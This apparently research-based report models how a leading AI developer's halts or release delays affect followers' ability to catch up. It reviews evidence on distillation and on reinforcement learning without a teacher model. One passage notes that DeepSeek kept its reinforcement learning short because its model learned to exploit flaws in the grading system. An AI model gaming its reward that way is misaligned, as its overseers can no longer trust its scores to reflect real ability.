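| Follower's own rate | Gap before, in points | Gap it settles at | Months until half of the change has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 3.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 5.25 | 5.2 |

If the leader slows by 10%, its gap over the most independent follower halves. Without copying, that follower would fall behind by 0.2 points a month before the cut and 0.1 after it, so copying can make up the difference with half the gap. A 20% cut would eventually erase the gap, and any larger cut would let the follower pass the leader. For a follower whose own rate is 0.2 points a month, a 10% cut shrinks the gap by only an eighth. A follower that could only copy would slow down in step with the leader and stay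 six months behind.

So a modest, lasting slowdown loses the leader little ground to followers that depend on copying it and a lot to independent ones, though the loss builds up slowly enough that the leader could notice it and change course. The disagreement about copying matters most for this kind of slowdown. A three-month halt has much the same effect whichever follower the leader faces, but a 10% slowdown can be trivial or ruinous depending on how fast the follower progresses without copying. The evidence on that rate comes from attempts to train strong models without frontier outputs.

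### Holding back releases while work continues

Suppose the leader keeps building at full speed but releases each model three months later than before. Followers copy the leader's best released model, which still advances by a point a month once releases resume, so they still settle six points behind it. The leader's best unreleased model is another three points ahead, so the leader's internal lead grows from six months to nine, whatever the follower's own rate.

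The growth takes time. While the leader releases nothing new, followers close part of their gap to the released frontier. Three months into the delay, a follower with an own rate of 0.2 is 3.5 points behind the released frontier and 6.5 points behind the internal one. Its distance from the internal frontier then rises towards nine points over roughly the next year. With an own rate of 0.8, the rise takes several years.

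If the leader stopped releasing models but kept working, it would still advance internally by one point a month. Followers would match its last release after the times in the halt table, which are 6.7 months for a follower with an own rate of 0.8 and 12.1 months for one with an own rate of 0.2. When a follower caught up, the leader's internal lead over it would equal that same number of months. The lead would then grow by 0.2 points a month over the faster follower and 0.8 over the slower one.

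By then the public lead would be gone, and the leader would have lost its advantage in selling models. Sales still paid for the work at Mansfield's firms, so they launched products that others could copy. A leader that sells nothing new would need investors or a government to fund research whose results customers could not buy. If the money ran short, $r$ would fall and the internal lead would no longer grow as described.

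### What the equation leaves out

The equation does not describe peer rivals. A peer that progresses as fast as the leader without copying has $g=r$, so there is no steady gap. A six-month halt erases a six-month lead exactly, and the lead does not return when the leader resumes work. The equation also treats all the leading developers as a single developer.

A commenter on the forum post *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* expects theft by China. If a follower stole the leader's unreleased model, $c$ would apply to the leader's internal frontier rather than its public one, so delaying release would no longer add to the lead.

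The same post treats access to computing power as a separate question from how much American progress boosts Chinese progress. The equation holds computing power fixed. If tighter chip controls cut a follower's own rate from 0.5 to 0.25 on the day the leader halts, without changing its copying rate, the follower would catch up after 13.2 months instead of 8.3. Extra chips would let it catch up sooner.

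AI that speeds up AI research would make $r$ and $g$ rise with ability. A follower closing in on a halted leader would have better tools each month, so its rate would rise as the gap narrowed, whereas in the equation its progress slows. A leader that withheld its best model and used it for research would also speed up, and its internal lead could grow much faster than in the figures above. Which effect is larger depends on how much models help with research at each level of ability, which constant values of $r$ and $g$ cannot represent.

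The equation also assumes that ideas flow only from leader to follower. *America First* points out that Chinese developers pioneered several techniques now central to American models. Part of $r$ may therefore come from followers, in which case a leader that slowed them would also slow itself somewhat.

The most serious omission may be the followers' response. A halt gives them a reason to invest more, since the lead is suddenly within reach, and Benhabib and Spiegel's sketch suggests that they would move staff from copying to inventing as the gap closed. A follower with an own rate of 0.2 needs 12.1 months to draw level. Raising that rate to 0.5 as soon as the leader halted would cut the time to 7.2 months. Raising it to 0.8 would cut the time to 5.2 months, which is less than the leader's initial six-month lead.

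## Distillation experiments: what copying transfers and what it costs

How fast a follower can copy depends partly on how much ability one round of distillation transfers. Researchers have measured this many times since 2023, because anyone with a few chips and access to a stronger model can run the experiment. Most tested the student models on problems with short, checkable answers.

### From a list of questions to a trained student

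In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest procedure that would work. They collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematics problems from websites, and saved the reasoning trace and answer that Google's Gemini Flash Thinking produced for each. They discarded badly formatted entries and any question that either of two models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family could solve. From the rest they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring long traces, which they took as a sign of difficulty.

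The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning it (training the finished model further on the new examples) took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The hardest mathematics test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 30 problems from a contest that leads to the US national olympiad. The student solved 8 of them before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards, while its teacher solved 18. The student solved 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

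With only 30 problems, a difference of one or two means little. Still, careful selection seems to have helped, since a student trained on 1,000 random examples solved only 11. A student trained on all 59,000 solved 16, but its training took 56 times as much computing.

Nearly half of the 1,000 saved answers were wrong. Muennighoff and colleagues kept them because they wanted to pass on the reasoning process more than the results. They think so few examples are enough because the student model's original training already included a great deal of reasoning, and fine-tuning only activated it.

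Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, offered the same explanation after training a student on 817 examples. It scored 57.1% on AIME, where earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data had reached 6.5%. They argue that the number of examples needed depends on how much the student already knows and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge. If so, a few hundred examples can bring out an ability but can't supply missing knowledge. The 817 examples also took more work to produce than their number suggests, because the team started from tens of millions of problems and used strong reasoning models, including R1, to find the hard ones.

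### Larger sets of examples

DeepSeek used far more data for the students it released with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from a partly trained version of R1, keeping only correct answers. It added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions and other subjects. It then fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on the whole set, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

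DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science questions | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
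| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distillation clearly worked better, but the result applies to small models. DeepSeek's much larger R1-Zero scored far above 47% with reinforcement learning alone, and the company found that this kind of training depends heavily on the size and quality of the starting model. A follower with enough chips to train a large model could therefore also do well without distillation.

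In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which steps of the procedure matter. In each, they changed one step and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, usually on 31,600 examples. Choosing good questions helped a lot, and asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question was a good way to get more data. Removing doubtful answers brought no significant gain.

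Guha and colleagues' final set had 1.2 million examples. They report that the student trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, beat DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student by 15.3 points on AIME 2025 and 20.5 points on graduate-level science. The science margin would be under 5 points if DeepSeek's student were given the 49.1% that DeepSeek had reported, rather than the 33.2% that Guha and colleagues measured.

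### Why imitation disappointed in 2023

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) were much more pessimistic about copying in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), mostly from conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. The fine-tuned models picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

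A narrower attempt in the same study worked. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs about facts from Wikipedia, and a student model trained on them quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. They concluded that open models would gain more from better base models (models that have had only their initial, general training on text) than from more imitation.

Since then, base models have been trained on much more mathematics. Ye and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, and they put Llama 3's mathematical training data alone at 3.7 trillion. Teacher models now produce long reasoning traces, and the traces from R1, Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ were visible. The data sets have also grown, and R1's samples total about 4.3 billion tokens.

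The later successes also resemble the narrow experiment of 2023 more than the broad one, since researchers trained and tested the models on mathematics and code. The base model still matters a great deal. With the same 800,000 samples, DeepSeek's smallest student, at 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6%.

### What distillation adds in 2026

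*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much traces add to answers alone by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On school-level word problems, the student scored 0.76% before training, 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% when traces were included. The low starting score suggests that part of the gain came from learning the expected answer format. On harder competition problems, the student scored 11.25% after training on questions and answers alone, and traces added only 1 to 5 percentage points. Summaries of traces also helped, though less than full traces, so showing only summaries makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it.

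On a narrow task, a small student model can do as well as the strongest models. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the combined scores of five leading models to predict which parts of a text attract readers' attention. The student kept 90% of the gain from combining the five, and its performance was not statistically distinguishable from that of the best single model. Processing each document cost a few hundredths of a cent.

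No public experiment isolates what distillation adds to a large, competitive model. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that distillation's share of the total gain is shrinking. He says outputs from closed models matter mainly early in training, when a developer fine-tunes on roughly a million examples to get the model to start reasoning. The developer then uses more data, more filtering and extensive reinforcement learning, which, he says, now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes the same view, calling frontier outputs a fantastic starting point for reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Both are informed judgements about other companies' training, which neither writer measured.

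### When the teacher marks the student's work

In the experiments so far, the student studied text the teacher had written. When it works alone, it will make mistakes the teacher would not have made and reach situations its training examples never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the response while the teacher assesses every token. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) describes the benefit as a smaller mismatch between training and use.

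Take the earlier question about pens, where each group of three costs 2 euros. Suppose the student writes that each group costs 3 euros. The teacher reads the student's text up to that number and gives a high probability to "2" and a low one to "3". Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at exactly that word. Reinforcement learning would have told it only that the final answer was wrong. In symbols, the student writes a reply $y$ to question $x$, and training lowers

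$$\sum_{t} D\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),\; p(\cdot \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each possible next token, and $D$ measures how far apart they are.

According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Alibaba reported that the method gave better results for its Qwen3 models than reinforcement learning did, with about a tenth of the GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip). But the method needs the teacher's probabilities, which a company that sells access to a closed model can keep hidden. In the version that *SAIL* (2026) uses, the teacher and the student must also divide text into tokens in compatible ways. A follower can meet both conditions by using an open-weight model or one of its own as the teacher, but will find it hard with a rival's closed model.

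Most of the leading developers that Hugging Face surveyed distil from their own models. They use reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in mathematics, code and tool use from the same base model, then distil them all into one student of the same size. DeepSeek used this method for DeepSeek-V4, and NVIDIA used it for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A halt by the frontier leader would not stop this kind of distillation.

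### The price of a copy

The fine-tuning run for s1 took about 7 GPU-hours. It cost about $14 at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumes for a similar chip. The table compares this with the costs of R1 and the base models. R1 stands in for s1's real teacher, Gemini.

| Training run | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| s1, final run on 1,000 examples | $14 | 7 GPU-hours |
| s1, run on all 59,000 examples | $790 | 394 GPU-hours |
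| 32B student on R1's 800,000 samples | A few thousand dollars | Rough estimate |
| R1, starting from its base model | $294,000 | 147,000 GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1 | About $4.6 million | Rough estimate |
| A 32B base model trained on as much text | About $4 million | Rough estimate |

The estimates use a common rule of thumb, that training takes six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, and assume a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. DeepSeek-V3-Base uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

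The $14 and $294,000 figures both leave out the cost of the base model, so the 21,000-fold difference between them overstates how much cheaper copying is than inventing. Muennighoff and colleagues could download their base model free because Alibaba had already paid for it. On these estimates, turning DeepSeek-V3-Base into R1 accounted for only about 6% of the total cost of training both models. A follower that trained its own base model and copied everything else would therefore have saved at most about 6% of the computing in the final runs.

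The larger saving is probably in research. DeepSeek's $294,000 does not include its preparatory experiments on a smaller model. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on models too small to benefit, a system for grading individual steps of reasoning, and a search method borrowed from game-playing programs, none of which worked well enough. A follower with successful reasoning traces can skip some of this work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most computing power, which can run more experiments.

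The student's $14 price is also incomplete, because it leaves out the cost of the teacher's answers. DeepSeek spent about $10,000 on computing to create its fine-tuning data. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a buyer would spend $43,000 on 4.3 billion tokens, more than the fine-tuning itself cost. The $14 also leaves out staff and trial runs, and Guha and colleagues needed more than 1,000 trial runs.

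These prices are from early 2025, when reinforcement learning was a small part of the total cost. As its share grows, a follower that could copy the results would save more money. But if Lambert is right, fine-tuning on a teacher model's outputs now reproduces less of what reinforcement learning adds.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary training for models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, it does better to use the computing to train the student directly. If the teacher already exists, for example because another developer trained it, distillation is more efficient up to a certain amount of computing, which rises with the size of the student. With enough data or computing, ordinary training does at least as well.

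### Whether a student stops at its teacher's level

The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The s1 and R1 students fit this description, since they came close to their teachers on AIME but did not beat them. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. But a released model is weak evidence about distillation, because its developer will also have trained it in other ways.

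In controlled experiments, Busbridge and colleagues found that some student models predicted ordinary web text better than their teachers did. Improving the teacher helped the student only up to a point, after which the student got worse. The researchers attribute this to a gap in learning capacity between the two, which made better teachers harder to imitate. The students learned from the teacher's full output probabilities, so the numbers may not apply to students that learn only from its text.

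Guha and colleagues found a similar result with text alone. QwQ-32B scored lower on average than R1, but models trained on its traces did better, averaging 71.6 points on mathematics tests compared with 64.8 for students of R1. Lambert reports that other open projects have also struggled to make use of the strongest available teachers. If this holds for larger students, withholding a leader's newest model may hinder followers less than the model's test scores suggest.

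Developers can also supplement a single teacher's signal with other teachers or with a reward for correct results. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a student distilled from several specialist models that matched or beat the strongest of them in most areas. The model's successor, MiMo-V2.5, combines the teacher's assessment with a reward for correct results. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that this reward keeps the student from being limited to any one teacher's ability, because the student can improve by succeeding where the teacher would have failed.

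The s1 student models had no reinforcement learning after distillation. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) examined the claim that s1's student improves the longer it thinks, as OpenAI's o1 does. Most of the difference in scores came from cutting the student's thinking short, which made it do worse, and little came from extending it. Models trained by reinforcement learning exceed their earlier best scores when they learn to think for longer. If the leader stopped, a follower would need this further training to move past the level of the leader's released models.

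### From mathematics to long tasks

The experiments with s1, OpenThoughts and the models distilled from R1 used exam questions and self-contained programming problems. They did not test work that takes hours and many steps, such as repairing a large program, which is where the value of an AI agent lies.

The available evidence suggests that skill transfers unevenly even between related subjects. When Guha and colleagues trained a student model only on QwQ's mathematics traces, it averaged 71.6 on mathematics tests and 10.9 on coding tests. A student model trained only on QwQ's coding traces averaged 58.7 on mathematics and 29.5 on coding.

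R1 itself shows a similar gap, although it learned mainly by reinforcement learning. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, twice the score of DeepSeek-V3, which was built on the same base model without the long reasoning training. On real software repairs, it led by only 49.2% to 42.0%. DeepSeek said it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt takes so long.

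To copy an agent, a follower therefore probably needs records of agents at work and a set of tasks to collect them on. Lambert says finding the questions is now often the hardest part of distillation, especially when each comes with a carefully designed environment for the model to act in. On-policy distillation can handle such tasks. In *SAIL*, the teacher scores everything the student writes during a task, using the same tool results the student received. But *SAIL* uses specialist teachers from its own project, so it doesn't show how much a follower could learn by observing a rival's agent from outside.

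### Open-weight teachers

Open-weight models already make good teachers for the kinds of problems in these experiments. Guha and colleagues built OpenThoughts with two of them, R1 and then QwQ-32B. Muennighoff and colleagues later replaced their Gemini traces with R1 traces and got a better student.

Companies also distill from open models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines trained its own base model for Inkling, then used text from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to learn from because developers can modify and experiment with them. Open models also provide the token probabilities that on-policy distillation needs.

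A closed model is harder to replace as a teacher in fields where open models are weak. Lambert's example is CritPt, a benchmark of physics problems on which American developers are far ahead. A follower could use a leading model's answers to get started on such problems.

Some of the open teachers' ability may have come from closed models, and not always through deliberate copying. DeepSeek says it used no synthetic text to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, but that the web pages it collected included many answers written by OpenAI's models. A leader that stopped releasing models could not remove those answers from the web.

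Followers would also have closed models that they had not yet fully used as teachers. Lambert thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out too late to help train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, though it could help train their successors.

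## Training without frontier outputs: how far followers get alone

A follower that can no longer train on a leader's outputs still has reinforcement learning, its own older models and whatever computing power it can buy. Several developers have published training runs in which they deliberately used no outputs from rivals' models. These runs are the most direct evidence of how fast a follower can progress alone, though nearly all of them cover mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

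### How a model improves without a teacher

The developer needs a starting model, a large set of problems and a way to check answers. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times and then compares the attempts. Suppose it makes 16 attempts and 4 reach the right answer. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.25. Each attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ then gets the score

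$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}},$$

which is 1.73 for the correct attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less so. Nobody marks the individual steps. But over thousands of problems, habits that turn up more often in successful attempts, such as checking a result before giving it, become more common.

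If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, the model learns nothing because every attempt gets the same score. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves some of the time, and swap in harder ones as it improves. A model that almost never succeeds learns little this way, which is why a few examples from a teacher help most at the start.

### Runs with no teacher

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way from DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no fine-tuning beforehand. It rewarded only correct final answers and the required format. Over 10,400 steps the model made about 5.3 million attempts, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run took 198 hours on 512 chips and cost about $202,000. The model's reasoning grew longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

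*DeepSeek-R1* also gives scores for DeepSeek-V3 and for OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model of the time.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.2% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 59.1% | 75.8% | 75.7% |
| Programming problems | 36.2% | 50.0% | 63.4% |
| Real software repairs | 42.0% | 43.2% | 48.9% |
| Code editing in several languages | 49.6% | 12.2% | 61.7% |

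Without a teacher model, DeepSeek matched the leader on exam questions but remained well behind on programming problems. R1-Zero was much worse than DeepSeek-V3 at editing code. It also mixed languages and often ignored instructions. DeepSeek fixed most of these problems without outside help. It had human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions in a readable style, then began training R1 on the rewritten solutions. R1 scored 53.3% on code editing.

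The French company Mistral did something similar five months after R1. *Magistral* (2025) describes training Magistral Medium from Mistral's own Mistral Medium 3 by reinforcement learning alone. Much of the work was choosing problems. Mistral began with about 700,000 mathematics problems, had an older model try each one 16 times, and discarded those the model always failed or nearly always solved. It then trained a small model on the rest and used it to filter the whole collection again, because the older, weaker model had probably discarded hard problems that were solvable. This left 38,000 problems. Magistral Medium's score rose from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024 and from 29.1% to 59.4% on programming problems.

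Results vary more among smaller models. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares several 32-billion-parameter models trained from the same Qwen base, and the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. The table lists AIME 2024 scores after reinforcement learning without a teacher model.

| Model | Starting model | Before | After |
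|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| Magistral Medium | Mistral Medium 3 | 26.8% | 73.6% |
| DAPO-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 16.8% | 50.6% |
| ORZ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 16.8% | 41.9% |
| SimpleRL-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 16.8% | 27.3% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-Base | Not given | 56.4% |

Three teams started from the same Qwen model and finished more than 20 points apart, so a developer's skill at reinforcement learning matters a lot. None of them matched the 61.2% scored by a Qwen model that was simply trained on 920 examples from R1. Xiaomi's much smaller model came closer, and slightly beat the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

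Mistral also found a smaller advantage for distillation than DeepSeek had. It trained a 24-billion-parameter model in three ways. The version trained on Magistral Medium's traces scored 65.4% on AIME 2024 and 52.2% on programming problems. The version trained only by reinforcement learning scored 65.8% and 46.4%, and the version trained with both scored 70.7% and 55.8%. In DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters, distillation led by about 26 points on AIME 2024. Mistral's teacher model was weaker than R1, which would explain some of the difference, and Mistral could learn from what DeepSeek had published.

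Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is poor evidence of how far a developer can get alone because its training included distillation. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as much text. Other improvements contributed too, so distillation could have reduced the text needed by at most a factor of six.

By 2026 followers were doing well on much harder problems. AFP reported in July that Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The scores are evidence of ability, but they don't show whose outputs the models were trained on.

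In *Open models recap*, a podcast from the same month, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect says the Chinese model Kimi K3 was about as good at his coding work as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or 5.5, but missed unusual cases that OpenAI's newer models caught. He and Nathan Lambert doubt that distillation explains K3's quality. If it did, they argue, any company could catch up with K3 by fine-tuning on K3's outputs, and none had.

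### How independent the runs were

DeepSeek didn't deliberately train R1-Zero on another model's outputs, but the web data used to train its base model included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks the mathematics and code in that data contained a good deal of worked reasoning, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen. So R1-Zero doesn't show that a developer could have reached the same level if OpenAI had never existed.

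DeepSeek tried to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of o1 traces by repeating the R1-Zero experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba had released that model in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data could not have included o1 traces. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. On AIME 2025, whose problems didn't exist when Alibaba trained the model, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Reinforcement learning therefore works without traces from a reasoning model, although the result was far below R1-Zero's. The Qwen model's training data may also have included ordinary chatbot answers.

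Test questions may also have leaked into training data. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with its tests, though it acknowledges that its filter could not catch paraphrases. But R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad, which took place after the base model's training data ended, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain most of its improvement.

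Followers would still have old AI-written text after a halt, so it is less of a problem for predicting what they would do than it first appears. They would no longer get text from newer and better models, and that loss would matter more as they approached the leader's last released level.

Methods are harder to trace. DeepSeek's researchers devised GRPO by simplifying a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. Mistral then adopted GRPO and added refinements that other groups had published. Much of this exchange was between followers, who could continue it if the leader stopped publishing. But DeepSeek and Mistral both knew from OpenAI's o1 that long reasoning was worth pursuing.

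Epoch AI gives an example from biology of how much such hints can help a follower. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, it described the design only in general terms. Within seven months, a small academic team with no access to the training method had built a similar system. It scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2.

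A follower might also use a frontier model to grade attempts during reinforcement learning. The technology writer Ben Thompson has argued that this makes distillation more important as reinforcement learning grows. Lambert and Brand disagree, because a frontier model would be too slow and expensive to grade the tens of millions of attempts in a large run. If 20 to 40 million attempts averaged 50,000 tokens each, and reading them cost $10 per million tokens, the total would be $10 million to $20 million. A well-funded company could pay that, or have the frontier model grade only a sample, so the cost makes this approach less likely but doesn't rule it out. DeepSeek and Mistral graded attempts with rules and their own models.

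Coding assistants leave even less evidence, because a follower's engineers can use a rival's model every day without any of its text entering the training data.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

All these runs depend on the starting model occasionally succeeding. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether the training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They let models attempt each problem up to hundreds of times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@$k$, where $k$ is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

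$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. With 128 attempts at each problem, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once. Now suppose reinforcement learning raises the model's success rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but with more attempts the average can't exceed 50%, because the model never solves the second problem.

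Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. For most of the hardest problems the team checked by hand, at least one successful attempt contained valid reasoning, so the base models were not simply guessing.

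By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 did better than its base model no matter how many attempts both had, so the team concluded that distillation can bring in new patterns of reasoning. But R1 had learned much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning. The patterns were new to the smaller model, but the experiment doesn't rule out that R1's own training could have produced them.

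If the finding holds for large models, a follower without a teacher must train a better base model to exceed the limits of its current one. But the largest models tested had 32 billion parameters, and most of the training was short by 2026 standards. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would exceed the base model's limits.

Later work has not settled the matter. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) called the gains from reinforcement learning "a genuine enhancement", but when Yue and colleagues tested models from that project a month later, the base versions overtook the trained ones as the number of attempts grew. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossing for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training raised its score by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be a single problem,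 so the paper overstates the result by calling it decisive.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. In standard training, a model learns nothing from problems it always fails. A curriculum leads up to hard problems through easier ones, which can give the model some successes to learn from. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as debated, and noted that base models backtrack and check their work before any reinforcement learning.

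Even if the training only sharpens a model, it is useful, because an engineer who wants a program repaired usually can't sort through 128 attempts to find the good one. A developer can also use the trained model's best solutions as data for its next base model. The limit that Yue and colleagues describe applies to one round of training, and a follower that keeps building larger base models can raise it.

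### Two views of a cut-off

Larger base models need more chips. People who study Chinese developers disagree about whether a shortage of chips or a loss of frontier outputs would hold them back more.

On one view, cutting off frontier outputs would barely slow followers. Lambert and Brand think starting from frontier examples can save a few months in a new field, but strong abilities come from reinforcement learning. A follower could replace those examples by having its model attempt problems many times and keeping the successes, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. It could also pay human experts to write solutions, as American developers do. Both cost more than distillation, but China has plenty of capable mathematicians and programmers, and Lambert and Brand had heard that Chinese developers were beginning to buy training data from outside firms. The hard part would still be building varied tasks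 and checkers that a model can't trick, and a rival's outputs help little with that.

This view is well supported for mathematics and code, but weaker where no reliable checker exists. For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek relied on examples from human annotators and kept reinforcement learning short, because its model learned to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. The view also depends on a follower having enough chips for the extra attempts.

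Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It considers three ways to make up for such a shortage: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and training on the leader's outputs, known as distillation. Only invention could put a follower ahead, but it depends on experiments, which take up most of a developer's computing power. The richest companies can also pay for the best researchers. Copying methods helps both sides, because leaders also read followers' papers. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

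The evidence for this guess is thin. Epoch looked at DeepSeek's distilled models, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's small models, which differ in what they save and in how much ability they lose. It did not measure how fast a follower improves alone. Epoch did observe that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. This suggests that followers do a good deal of their own research, since they would be unlikely to experiment so much if copying gave them the answers.

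Chan's (2026) testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, falls between these views. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan says distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress and points to methods that save computing power. For example, DeepSeek found a way for models to handle long texts with less computation, and other Chinese developers adopted it. He expects export controls to slow China in the near term but not to stop its progress in the long run.

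The two views conflict less than they seem to. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips can be far behind and still progress nearly as fast, provided its chip supply grows by the same percentage each year as the leader's. The chip shortage determines how far behind the follower is, while its own rate of progress depends on how fast its supply grows and how well it finds new methods.

### A range for the own rate

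None of the published runs measures monthly progress, so any estimate of the own rate needs assumptions. The following calculation is an illustration. Take the leader's normal progress as 1 point a month, and suppose that a share $s$ of it comes from more computing power and the rest from better methods and data. The follower's own rate is then

$$g = s\,k+(1-s)\,m,$$

where $k$ compares the percentage growth of the follower's computing power with the leader's, and $m$ compares how fast they find better methods and data. With $s$ at one half, the own rates are:

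| Speed at finding methods, $m$ | Computing power grows as fast as the leader's | Grows half as fast | Does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

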